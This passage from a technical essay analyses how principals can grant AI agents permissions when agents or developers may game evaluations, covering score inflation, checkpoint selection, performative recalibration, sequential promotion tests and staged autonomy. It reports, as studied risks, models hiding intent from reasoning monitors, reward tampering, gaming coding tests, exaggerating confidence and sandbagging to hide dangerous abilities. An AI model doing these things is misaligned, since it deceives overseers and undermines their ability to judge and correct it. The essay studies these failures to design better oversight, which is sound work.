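The trilemma is compatible with the reserve remedy. Under the trilemma, every refusal counts as a failure of autonomy and every exaggeration as a failure of honesty, but a principal who only wants to approve the right agents can accept refusals and exaggerations. The two analyses also share most of their assumptions, namely that the agent knows its chance of success, the principal knows the weights and commits to a rule, and the score applies to every task. Lovén and colleagues state the last one explicitly.

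Their result on the best approval rule is narrower than Lovén and Tarkoma's because it covers only the Brier score. It also requires every task to carry the same reward, just as Lovén and Tarkoma use a single value of approval. If approval for some tasks were worth only a quarter as much, agents would exaggerate by at most 0.15 on them, and the bar of 0.7 would wrongly refuse agents whose chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.55. A principal who can see which tasks are worth more should set a separate bar for each kind.

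The trilemma requires honesty on each task, which most calibration checks don't measure. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half, and always reports 70%. Over many tasks, it succeeds 70% of the time, so a check of reported confidence against success rates would find nothing wrong. Yet the reports can't help the principal tell which tasks the agent is more likely to complete.

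Even when exaggeration shows up in success rates, detecting it takes many outcomes. Lovén and colleagues' bound implies that about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with a 5% risk of error in either direction. For an exaggeration half as large, the number is four times as high.

Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations of *Best-of-N* selection, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the one that scores best. The results supported all five hypotheses and were similar for two further families of open-weight models. This kind of selection can favour exaggerated confidence without deliberate deception by any model. They caution that their largest measured effects come from a method that inflates them.

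They suggest two ways to keep reports honest, both of which accept that some tasks won't get automatic approval. One is to enforce truthful reports and pass tasks that fall below the approval bar to a competent person or a stronger model. This assumes someone can block or cancel any misreport, which is most of the original problem. The other is to have a separate critic estimate the chance of success and reward it only for accuracy. The critic has no reason to exaggerate because it gains nothing from approval, but it has to know as much about the task as the agent does. Small errors in its estimates also matter more for approval than for its score. An error of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the average Brier penalty, but can put any task within 5 points of the bar on the wrong side.

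## When training shapes the score

In the cases so far, an agent's capability was fixed before the test, and the agent could only hide or overstate it. But training can also raise the score, which matters most under a rising schedule, where high scores bring more access. A developer may train its model for the test to gain that access. The test may also supply the training reward, so that training pushes the model towards whatever the grader scores highly. Or a developer may produce many versions of a model and keep the ones that pass, without training any of them on the test.

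### Strategy and selection

Bergemann and colleagues give two explanations for why a model's behaviour in tests may mislead. The first is *strategic awareness*, where the model understands that it is being tested and that the result will affect how people treat it. The second, which they call *evolutionary*, is the selection effect described earlier, in which models that misbehave without being caught are not retrained, whether or not they understand why.

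They cite several findings to support the evolutionary explanation. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it keeps exploiting the task. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that training on simple ways of gaming a task can lead to more serious tampering with rewards. Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models often game coding tasks without writing down any plan to deceive, so an evaluator who searches a model's reasoning for bad intentions would miss much of the gaming.

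The two explanations require different remedies. A penalty for inflated scores may deter a developer or a model that anticipates it, but it does not prevent inflation that arises by selection if nobody knows the scores are inflated.

Developers have reported some signs of both. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Anthropic found that a training snapshot related to its model Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader as training went on. They also cite the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI reports that the model often reasoned explicitly about the purpose of an evaluation. Neither finding shows that a score was too high. A model that has learned what its grader looks for may still do the work properly.

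There is more direct evidence of contamination by leaked test questions. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes it as a well-studied failure and cites audits and surveys by Sainz, Balloccu, Xu and their co-authors. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that contamination is also a concern in current permission decisions. The paper focuses more on a subtler problem, where a developer trains a model for the *kind* of task a test contains without seeing any of its questions. The model does get better at those tasks, and a check for leaked questions finds nothing, but the model's score overstates its ability at other tasks.

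### Keeping whichever version passes

Developers save versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, as training proceeds. Suppose an inadequate checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a developer tests ten inadequate checkpoints and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With twenty checkpoints it is 64%. The developer need not intend to cheat, and the test questions can be completely secret.

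Suppose also that adequate checkpoints pass 80% of the time, and that half of all training runs produce only adequate checkpoints and the other half only inadequate ones. If each developer submits one checkpoint, about 6% of the models that pass are inadequate. If each submits ten and releases one that passes, 29% of the released models are inadequate.

Checkpoints from the same run are similar, so their errors usually aren't independent. If they share half of the error variance, the chance that at least one of ten inadequate checkpoints passes falls from 40% to about 25%. A principal who knows that there were ten independent attempts can restore the 5% rate by moving the cutoff from 1.64*τ* to 2.57*τ* above the inadequate model's capability, which lowers the false-pass rate of each attempt to 0.5%. Or she can test the chosen checkpoint again with new questions. Only 5% of the inadequate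 checkpoints that passed by luck will pass again, which lowers the overall rate to 2%. She has to either know about the failed attempts or insist on a final test that the developer hasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

A fresh test removes luck but not *test-specific skill*, which is whatever raises the score without raising the capability the test is meant to measure. Suppose checkpoints' scores vary because of capability (variance 0.04), test-specific skill (0.04) and luck (0.08). The highest-scoring of ten checkpoints will score about 0.62 above the average. Half of that lead comes from luck, a quarter from test-specific skill and a quarter, about 0.15, from capability. On new questions of the same kind, the lead will shrink to about 0.31, and half of it will still come from test-specific skill.

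### What a cutoff does to training

When the developer trains for the test, or the test supplies the reward, the shape of the schedule determines which models feel the most pressure. Let *x* be the performance a model shows and *k* the cutoff for the higher tier. If that tier is worth 1, the expected reward is

Φ((*x* − *k*)/*τ*),

and a small improvement in performance raises it at the rate φ((*x* − *k*)/*τ*)/*τ*. With *τ* = 0.4:

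| Performance relative to the cutoff | Chance of the higher tier | Gain per unit of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| −0.8 | 2% | 0.13 |
| −0.4 | 16% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

If the training reward is the expected tier, a model may improve at a speed proportional to how much a small increase in capability raises that reward. In that case, climbing from 1.2 below the cutoff to 0.8 below takes about 13 times as long as going from 0.4 below to 0.4 above. Weak models therefore barely improve, while models near the cutoff pass it quickly and then slow down, so they cluster just above it.

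A developer that weighs costs and benefits produces the same pattern. Suppose it can raise the performance a model shows by training for the test, at a cost of *κ* per unit, without changing the model's capability *c*. With *G* as the value of the higher tier, its payoff is

*G*Φ((*x* − *k*)/*τ*) − *κ*(*x* − *c*).

This problem mirrors the earlier one, so a developer that inflates the score stops as far above the cutoff as an agent hiding its ability stopped below it. With *G* = 1, *κ* = 0.5, *k* = 0 and *τ* = 0.4, that point is 0.47. Every model with a capability between −1.29 and 0.47, which is 58% of them, ends up there, a pattern economists call *bunching*. Each of these models has an 88% chance of passing. Among models with a capability below 0, 71% get the higher tier, compared with 12% if nobody trained for the test. Because of the noise, the principal would see a broad hump of scores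 above the cutoff rather than a spike.

She could raise the cutoff to 1.29, so that only developers whose models have a capability above 0 find the extra training worthwhile. As in the hiding problem, she would need to know *κ*, and developers of adequate models would have to pay for training that doesn't improve their models.

Making the jump smaller is better if a useful intermediate permission exists. No developer gains by inflating a score when the gain per unit never exceeds *κ*. Splitting the jump of 1 into two jumps of 0.5, with cutoffs at 0 and 1.4, keeps this gain just below 0.5 everywhere. Three tiers would then leave scores uninflated, whereas two tiers caused most models to bunch. This is another reason to add a tier, besides the accuracy gains from the quantization problem.

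### How much weight to give an inflated score

Suppose the permission rises smoothly with the score. If training for the test raised every score by the same amount, the principal could subtract that amount and lose nothing. But some developers are better at this training than others, or care more about the result. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what the principal should do in this case.

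Let *β* be the weight she places on the score, so that an agent with score *s* gets permission *βs*. Let *g* be an agent's responsiveness, meaning how far it raises its score through test-specific skill for each unit of weight. One way to derive this behaviour is to suppose that raising the score by *d* costs *d*²/(2*g*). The agent gains *β* for each unit of score, so it stops at *d* = *βg*, and its score is

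*s* = *c* + *βg*.

Assume that *c* and *g* are independent with a variance of 1, and leave out luck. The average of *g* doesn't matter, because the principal can subtract its effect, so set it to zero. The ideal permission is again *c*, and the average squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in capability. The second comes from test-specific skill. It rises with the fourth power of the weight *β* because agents inflate their scores in proportion to *β*, and the principal then multiplies that inflation by *β*.

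A naive principal studies scores from a time when nothing depended on them, finds that they match capability exactly, and sets *β* = 1. Once agents respond, her loss is 1, the same as if she had ignored the test.

A more careful principal collects the inflated scores and estimates the best weight for them, which is

1/(1 + *β*²),

where *β* is the weight that agents responded to. If she starts at 1, the new estimate is 0.5. Agents then inflate less, so the next estimate is 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The estimates settle at 0.682, where the weight she uses and the weight she estimates are the same.

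She can do better still by choosing the weight that minimises the loss once she accounts for the agents' response. This weight satisfies 2*β*³ + *β* = 1, so *β* ≈ 0.590.

| Rule | Weight used | Average loss | Weight that looks best afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take scores at face value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-consistent | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| Best with commitment | 0.590 | 0.289 | 0.742 |

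At a weight of 0.682, she makes the best use of the scores she has, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost no loss from underusing them, and it makes the scores more informative. Lowering the weight to 0.590 cuts the loss from poor information by 0.060 and adds only 0.031 from underusing the scores.

The last row of the table shows why commitment matters. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.590, the best weight for their scores is 0.742, and using it would cut the loss to 0.258. If agents expect this change, they will inflate their scores more, and repeated adjustment brings the weight back to 0.682. Frankel and Kartik add that competition can also push the weight up, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses out to banks that don't. Similarly, a company choosing among AI agents has no reason to give a leaderboard less weight than the current scores justify,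 because its choice hardly affects how developers train. A regulator or a large platform would have to set the lower weight.

The argument still holds when luck is added. With *τ* = 0.5, the self-consistent weight is 0.61 and the best committed weight is 0.54. When more depends on the score, agents inflate it more, and the best weight falls if *c* and *g* are independent. In a tiered schedule, a lower weight means smaller differences in permissions between tiers.

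The result depends on test-specific skill being worthless. Frankel and Kartik note that the ability to prepare for a test may also help in later work. If the principal values that ability enough, putting less weight on the score can be a mistake.

### Combining several tests

A principal usually has several tests, some easier to train for than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to this case and introduces an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that sees every result and publishes a single combined score. The decision-maker sees only that score and uses it as well as possible.

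Suppose test A measures capability exactly unless agents train for it, with responsiveness as before, while test B can't be trained for but has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Solving for the best weights gives:

| Arrangement | Weight on test A | Weight on test B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker sees both results | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Decision-maker sees one combined score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
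| Decision-maker commits to a rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The combined score does better than full disclosure because the decision-maker can't put more weight on test A after the fact. The intermediary gives less weight to the test that developers can train for and more to the other test, so that the score stays correct on average. Ball proves that this pattern holds more generally. A test loses more weight if agents differ more in their ability to distort it, or if it would have been more informative without distortion.

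An evaluation body that can't set permissions could therefore improve other people's decisions by publishing one index instead of separate benchmark results. In this example, that recovers about 70% of the benefit of commitment. But outsiders couldn't check how the body had combined the results. They also couldn't see whether an agent was strong in one area and weak in another, which a principal with a separate schedule for each permission needs to know.

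### When recalibration settles down

Many principals will keep adjusting their rule as new scores arrive. Machine learning researchers study this process as *performative prediction*, where using a prediction changes the data it is meant to predict. A rule is *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the data that result from using it. The weight of 0.682 is stable in this sense. A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower loss when each rule is evaluated on the data that result from using it. The optimal weight is 0.590.

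*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a condition under which repeated recalibration converges to a single stable rule:

*ε* < *γ*/*L*.

Here *ε* measures how strongly the data shift when the rule changes. *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *L* is an upper limit on how fast the loss's slope changes as the rule or the data change. So the process converges if the data don't shift too strongly when the rule changes. If the condition fails, the process may still converge, but this isn't guaranteed.

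In the single-test example, suppose the standard deviation of *g* is *v* instead of 1, so that the re-estimated weight is 1/(1 + *v*²*β*²). Recalibration settles if *v* is below 2. At *v* = 3, the principal eventually alternates between weights of 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, agents inflate their scores heavily, so she cuts it. The scores then look reliable again, so she raises it. Her average loss over the cycle is about 3, three times what she would lose by ignoring the test. A stable weight exists, at 0.40 with a loss of 0.60, but this procedure never reaches it.

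Moving only halfway to the new estimate each time fixes the problem here and gets her close to 0.40 within three rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) studies a related remedy, retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and proves that it converges for a broader class of problems than standard recalibration does.

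A stable rule can still be a poor one. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that introduced the framework, identifies conditions under which a stable rule has nearly the lowest possible loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that outside such conditions it can be far from optimal. In the original example, the stable rule's loss is only about 10% above the minimum. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the agents best at inflating scores are the least capable. The self-consistent rule can then do hardly better than ignoring the scores, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

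To find the best rule, the principal has to know how agents would respond to weights she isn't currently using. She can learn this by deliberately changing the weight and then measuring capability in a way agents haven't trained for. Miller and colleagues give conditions under which the loss has a single minimum, so this search can't get stuck at a worse one. A loss that is well behaved for fixed data isn't guaranteed to have a single minimum when agents respond to the rule. An AI evaluator also gets few chances to experiment, because each generation of models differs in its capabilities as well as in its response to the rule.

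### Tests that leave things out

In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator knows some of the tasks that society cares about, the developer knows some that she doesn't, and some are unknown to both. The developer has limited training resources and chooses where to use them.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that when the set is incomplete, no such test can guarantee the best result for society. They propose that the evaluator keep her tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer will then train for whatever tasks it thinks she might have, which can include tasks she has never thought of.

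A simplified version of their simulation has two equally important skills, only one of which the evaluator can test. The squares of the two skill levels must sum to at most 1, and the model's value to society is the average of the two levels.

| Developer's belief about the test | Skill levels | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to test the first skill | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% likely to test the first | 0.99 and 0.11 | 0.55 |
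| 60% likely to test the first | 0.83 and 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Equally likely to test either | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 |

The evaluator gets nearly the full benefit even if the developer's belief is somewhat wrong. But secrecy helps only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. If she never uses a task for the second skill, the developer will eventually notice, and the value will drop back to 0.50.

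Truong and colleagues put a bound on this leakage. If the evaluator reveals *n* tasks in each of *t* rounds and *N* tasks matter in all, then under their assumptions about the developer's initial belief the loss to society is at most

4*B* × *nt*/(*nt* + *N*),

where *B* is the largest possible difference in performance on any task. The loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so the bound is informative only until she has revealed a third of *N*. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, that takes about 33 rounds.

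She can slow the leakage by using fewer tasks, which makes the scores noisier, or offset it by finding and filling the gaps in her test. Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks per round. If she corrects a fraction *r* of her task mix in each round and task scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, it is

*n* = *σrN*/(√(*rN*) − *σ*).

With *N* = 400, *r* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.5, this gives about 3.4 tasks. A score based on three or four pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of about 27 percentage points, which is far too noisy for most permission decisions. The rule gives equal weight to a unit of score variance and a unit of lost social value, but a principal placing individual agents in tiers should give more weight to the variance.

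Truong and colleagues also ran simulations based on 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions. They summarised its 13,542 questions as mixtures of eight skills and let the evaluator know only about tasks that used four of them. Without corrections, the loss grew over time, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was publishing everything and updating rarely, which they consider the default for many benchmarks. Because the simulations used real question data but simulated the developer's behaviour, they test the logic of their model rather than how companies behave.

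Developers could help fill the gaps by sharing better tests, but they won't willingly share all of them. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays an agent for a task without knowing what it costs the agent. The agent gains by revealing a metric that identifies the most costly cases, because the principal will then pay more for them, but it prefers to conceal one that identifies the cheapest cases. The agent may also do best by adding some noise to a metric before revealing it, which can leave both sides better off than concealing it would.

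### Asking how the developer prepared

The principal could also ask the developer how much it trained the agent for the test and lower the score accordingly. *Multidimensional screening of strategic candidates* (Vravosinos, 2025) shows why she may not get a useful answer. In the paper, a test measures a mixture of a candidate's talent and training, and the candidate can document only the training. It can withhold evidence of training but can't invent any, so it can appear less prepared than it was but not more prepared.

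Suppose the test score is *talent* + *b* × *training*, while the candidate's value to the principal is *talent* + *a* × *training*. If the principal sees the score *s* and evidence of training *e*, and takes the evidence as complete, her estimate of the candidate's value is

*s* + (*a* − *b*)*e*.

When *a* is larger than *b*, evidence of training raises the estimate, so the candidate will show it. When *b* is larger, the evidence lowers the estimate because the principal attributes more of the score to preparation. The candidate then does better to withhold it, as a student might by claiming not to have studied.

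Training aimed at a particular AI test is an extreme case of the second kind. It raises the score but has little or no value to the principal, so *a* is close to zero. A developer would be marked down for admitting to heavy preparation but would keep its full score if it said nothing.

Vravosinos proves that in this case the best scheme never uses both the test and evidence of training for the same candidate. It accepts some highly trained candidates on their evidence alone, which saves the cost of testing them, and judges the others by the test alone. This favours highly trained candidates over more talented ones, even if the principal cares only about talent. Cheap testing reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

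A principal who controls dangerous permissions should hesitate to follow Vravosinos in accepting candidates without a test, because Vravosinos assumes that a bad candidate can do only limited harm to the principal. The result about withholding evidence is more useful. If she wants records of training data, she should either require them from every developer and have someone check that they are complete, or not penalise developers who volunteer them. If she can do neither, she can estimate the inflation by comparing a model's score on the old test with its score on a fresh one, as OpenAI did for Astra.

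### Hidden tests, random cutoffs and separate graders

A *hidden test set* prevents a developer from training on the exact questions. It works less well against training for the same kind of task, and, as the checkpoint arithmetic showed, it doesn't stop a developer with unlimited submissions from selecting the version that scores best. A principal should therefore limit submissions as well as hide the questions. But private benchmarks can make evaluations harder to audit and less accountable to the public, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

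A *random cutoff* has the same effect on incentives as random noise in the scores. Enough randomness in the cutoff would therefore stop developers from inflating scores in the bunching example, just as noise stopped agents from hiding their ability. The principal must draw the cutoff only once for each model, because if it drew a new one for each attempt, a developer could resubmit the model until the cutoff was low.

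Randomness helps here because it smooths the jump at the cutoff and because inflating a score takes resources. It only spreads out the pressure to inflate scores, since a model that goes from far below the cutoff to far above it gains the same amount as before. If the tier is itself the training reward and training takes no resources, a random cutoff exposes more models to the pressure, though each faces less of it. Randomness helps less where the schedule is already smooth. Ball shows that random linear scores can't outperform the best fixed one.

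*Separate graders* look like the most promising of the three remedies. The developer trains with one grader, and the principal assesses the model with another that the developer can't use for training. Suppose that, in the single-test example, the graders differ enough that only half of the test-specific skill carries over (*v* = 0.5). The self-consistent weight then rises to 0.85, and the loss falls from 0.318 to 0.152. Commitment alone lowered the loss only to 0.289, and combining it with separate graders lowers the loss to 0.141. The principal therefore gains much more from making the score harder to inflate than from choosing the ideal weight for an inflated score.

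The gain depends on how different the graders are. Two AI judges built on similar models may reward the same superficial features, so nearly all of the test-specific skill carries over. The second grader can also lose its independence even if nobody trains on its marks. If it fails a model and the developer changes the training until a version passes, each rejection helps select the final model. After ten rounds, the second grader's false-pass rate is closer to 40% than to 5%. The principal therefore needs to count how often each grader has influenced development and replace it before that count gets large.

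## Moving agents between tiers over time

Until now the principal has placed each agent in a tier once. She can also start an agent in a low tier, watch how it does, and move it up or down as evidence comes in. After each trial, she can promote the agent, refuse it, or keep testing.

### Promotion as a sequential test

Suppose an agent that passes 80% of its trials deserves promotion and one that passes 60% does not. The principal accepts a 5% chance of promoting the worse agent and a 5% chance of refusing the better one. If she fixes the number of trials in advance, she needs about 54. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, usually needs far fewer because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

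A pass is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as likely to come from the better agent as from the worse one. A failure is only 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 times as likely. The principal could multiply these ratios trial by trial, but adding their logarithms is easier:

- a pass adds ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.288;
- a failure subtracts ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.693.

She starts at zero, promotes the agent when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.944, and refuses it when the total falls to −2.944. From zero, she would promote an agent after eleven straight passes and refuse it after five straight failures. One failure cancels about 2.4 passes, so an agent that has failed four times needs 20 passes to be promoted.

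For the better agent, the average total at the end of the test is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65. Its total rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.0915 per trial, so it needs about 29 trials. The worse agent's total falls by an average of 0.105 per trial, so it needs about 25. Both figures are slightly low because they ignore how far the last trial overshoots the bound. An agent with a 70% pass rate needs about 43 trials by a similar approximation, and an unlucky run can go well beyond 54.

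*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes Wald's test for AI agents because each trial costs money. It cites the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, under which no other test with the same error limits needs fewer trials on average at either of the two pass rates. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), sequential methods have long been used in fields such as clinical trials, where researchers examine the data before a study ends.

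The bounds can also reflect which kind of error does more harm. A principal that is more worried about wrong promotions can allow fewer of them and accept more wrong refusals.

| Wrong promotions / wrong refusals allowed | Straight passes to promote | Straight failures to refuse | Average trials, better agent | Average trials, worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 11 | 5 | 29 | 25 |
| 1% / 10% | 16 | 4 | 42 | 21 |

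All of this assumes that trials are independent and that the pass rate stays the same. Eleven passes on near-copies of one task are much weaker evidence than eleven passes on unrelated tasks.

### Demotion and model updates

After promoting an agent, the principal can keep a similar total to detect a decline. Each failure now adds 0.693 and each pass subtracts 0.288, but the total never goes below zero. Without that floor, a long good record would hide a recent drop in performance. If she demotes the agent when the total reaches 2.944, she catches a fall in its pass rate from 80% to 60% after about 20 trials, by the standard approximation. An agent that still passes 80% of its trials is wrongly demoted about once in 165 trials, or somewhat less often.

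Several published designs make demotion easier than promotion. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent moves up on a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, while the system moves it down automatically when quality drops. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on network repairs, an agent must get good results on every measure for a minimum period before promotion. If its failures in one category of incident exceed a limit, it loses autonomy for that category only.

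*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a rule with different thresholds for promotion and demotion, so an agent's current tier depends partly on its history. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 70% and the principal reviews it every 50 trials. With a single cutoff at 70%, the agent changes tier at about half its reviews by luck alone. If promotion requires a score of at least 80% and demotion a score of 60% or less, it changes tier at about 8% of them.

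Updating the model breaks the assumption of a constant pass rate. Suppose an agent has 16 passes and 3 failures, for a total of 2.52, when an update lowers its pass rate from 80% to 60%. If the principal keeps the old total, two more passes in a row are enough for promotion, and she has about a 57% chance of promoting the weakened agent. If she starts again from zero, the chance is no more than 5%. But if she starts again after every update, a developer who updates often may never finish a test.

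She can compromise by carrying over only part of the record. Suppose she initially considered the two pass rates equally likely, and each update has a 10% chance of turning a good agent bad but never turns a bad agent good. An update then lowers the total from 2.52 to 1.61. However good the old record was, the odds that the new version is good are at most 9 to 1, a total of 2.20, so even an agent with a perfect history needs three more passes.

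### What a restricted agent can't show

An agent that isn't allowed to edit a database produces no record of how well it edits databases. If the principal promotes an agent wrongly, she will probably find out when it starts making mistakes, but if she wrongly refuses a promotion, she may never find out. Her records will therefore make her rule look too lenient, or stricter on bad agents than it needs to be, but never too harsh on good ones.

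An agent can build a track record before it is allowed to act. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each skill one of four levels, beginning with "shadow", where the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At the second level a person approves each draft, at the third a person checks a sample of completed actions, and at the fourth the agent acts freely and people audit it afterwards. Shadow work suits a task like sorting customer enquiries, where a reviewer can tell from the draft whether it is right. It shows much less about how well an agent negotiates a contract, because the other side never replies to the drafts. *The Agentic Company OS* leaves open how results should move a skill between levels.

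Real trial access teaches more but carries risk. Take the earlier permission with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, and suppose the agent is adequate with probability *p*. If the principal grants it for one period, she finds out whether the agent is adequate. In a second period, *L* times as long, she keeps an adequate agent and removes an inadequate one. A trial is worth

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) + *Lp*,

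which is positive when *p* is above 9/(10 + *L*). If she refuses the permission in the first period, she learns nothing and faces the same decision again.

The trial could also be supervised, which, as before, keeps half the benefit and cuts the harm to a tenth. The table gives the lowest *p* at which each kind of trial is better than refusing.

| Second period | Full access | Supervised access | Supervised, but reveals the truth only half the time |
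|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| As long as the first | 82% | 38% | 47% |
| Ten times as long | 45% | 8% | 14% |

An agent that could be useful for a long time can be worth trying even if the principal wouldn't trust it with a single task. Supervision greatly reduces the expected loss from a trial, but it can also keep her from learning what she wants to know. With *p* = 0.6 and a second period ten times as long as the first, a supervised trial is worth 5.94 if it always reveals the truth and 2.94 if it does so only half the time. A trial with full access is worth 3.00, slightly more than the less revealing supervised trial.

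Trials do little to justify granting permissions that could cause a disaster. If the harm is 99 instead of 9, full access needs *p* to be at least 90% even when the second period is ten times as long. The calculation also assumes that the agent will behave later as it does on trial, which may not be true if the agent expects its behaviour to affect its future access.

### The ratchet effect and career concerns

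Managers in planned economies often kept output down because a factory that beat its quota got a higher one the following year. Economists use the term *ratchet effect* for cases like this, where good performance now brings tighter terms later. *Career concerns* create the opposite incentive. A new employee works harder than current pay justifies because good results will lead to better jobs.

A falling schedule produces a ratchet effect, since an agent that reveals a dangerous ability faces restrictions from then on. The longer a result counts, the more the agent gains by hiding its ability. In the earlier example of deliberate underperformance, where an agent lost 0.5 for each unit of ability it withheld, noise of *τ* = 0.80 was enough to make every agent do its best. If one test decides access for five periods instead of one, and the agent loses no more by holding back than before, the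 noise must rise to *τ* = 3.99 to have the same effect. That lowers the test's reliability from 61% to 6%.

The principal could weaken the ratchet by letting test results expire, so that each test determines an agent's tier for only a short period. But she would then have to disregard last year's proof that an agent can break into a power company. If agents doubt that she will, her promise to let results expire has no effect.

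A rising schedule produces career concerns. Tian gives a small example in which two agents compete for one future deployment. An agent that performs at level *a* bears a cost of *a*²/2, and its chance of deployment is

½ + *μ*(*a* − the other agent's performance).

An agent that gets no reward for current performance still performs at *δVμ* if it values future deployment at *V* and discounts the future by *δ*. With *δ* = 0.9, *V* = 2 and *μ* = 0.4, that is 0.72. In Tian's model of strategic evaluation, where deployment becomes less likely as the score rises, the agent withholds 0.72 with the same numbers. The incentive from future access is equally strong in both cases, but it raises performance in the first and lowers it in the second.

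The competing agents gain nothing from their efforts, since each still has a 50% chance of winning. The principal gets better performance from both, but because they are identical in this model, she learns nothing about which to deploy.

It is doubtful that either incentive has much direct effect on a model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents don't inherently respond to career or reputational incentives as people do. But their developers do, and a developer that wants its agent promoted may train it to do well in the reviews. The two incentives can also conflict, as with the coding agent described earlier, whose skill at finding bugs leads its employer to loosen its terms and its developer to tighten them.

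### Staged autonomy without a track record

A principal would naturally increase an agent's access in stages as she learns to trust it. Tian finds another reason to do so, which comes from what the agent knows when the relationship begins. This reason would apply even if the principal learned nothing from the agent's work.

In each period *t*, the agent has a private type *η*ₜ, which is how much it values each unit of access. The principal grants access *q*, and the agent chooses how intensively to use it, *a*, between 0 and 1. Before payments, the agent gets

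*ηq* − (*γ*/2)(*a* − *ā*)²,

where *ā* is the intensity it prefers, and the principal gets *βqa* − *q*²/2. She can also charge for access, and she commits to the whole plan at the start.

An agent that values access highly can claim to value it less, accept a little less access and pay a lower price. To make honesty worthwhile, the principal has to leave such agents some profit, which economists call an *information rent*. The more access she gives to agents that value it less, the more tempting the false claim becomes and the more rent she has to leave. She therefore gives less than the efficient amount of access to every agent except those that value it most.

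The type changes over time. A fraction *λ* carries over from one period to the next, and the rest is new. When the plan begins, neither side knows the new part, so the principal can charge for its expected value in advance. The agent earns rent only on the part of its later types that it could predict from the first. If first types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, access is

*q* = *γ*/(*γ* − *β*²) × [*η*ₜ + *βā* − (1 − *η*₁)*λ*^(*t*−1)].

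The last term is the reduction caused by the agent's initial private information, and it shrinks by the factor *λ* every period.

A second reduction in access can grow over the same period. The principal wants an agent with more access to use it more intensively, but she may not be able to observe that use. If she can't, she has to rely on payments tied to results, which can provide an incentive no stronger than *ῑ*. When *βq* exceeds *ῑ*, she reduces access by a further (*β*/*γ*)(*βq* − *ῑ*).

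In this example, *β* = 0.4, *γ* = 0.8, *ā* = 0.3, *ῑ* = 0.32 and *λ* = 0.5, and the agent's type happens to stay at 0.68.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access if the principal knew everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reduction due to initial private information | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reduction due to weak incentives | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Access granted | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

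Access can fall from one period to the next. If the agent's type falls to 0.4 in the third period, the efficient level drops to 0.65 and the principal grants 0.55, down from 0.80 in the second. The reduction due to initial private information still shrinks as it would have if the type hadn't fallen. It would shrink much more slowly if types were more persistent. With *λ* = 0.9, it would still be 0.29 in the fourth period.

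Tian's result depends on charging for access, so it suits a platform dealing with developers better than a developer managing its own model. Tian's plan gives agents with higher types more access, so an agent that hides a high type pays less but also gets less access. A principal who wanted to restrict the strongest agents couldn't use the same plan.

### Underperforming to avoid removal

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, model the ratchet effect in its harshest form, where an agent that looks too dangerous loses everything. In a *bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and in the *survival* version the game ends if their total reward falls too low.

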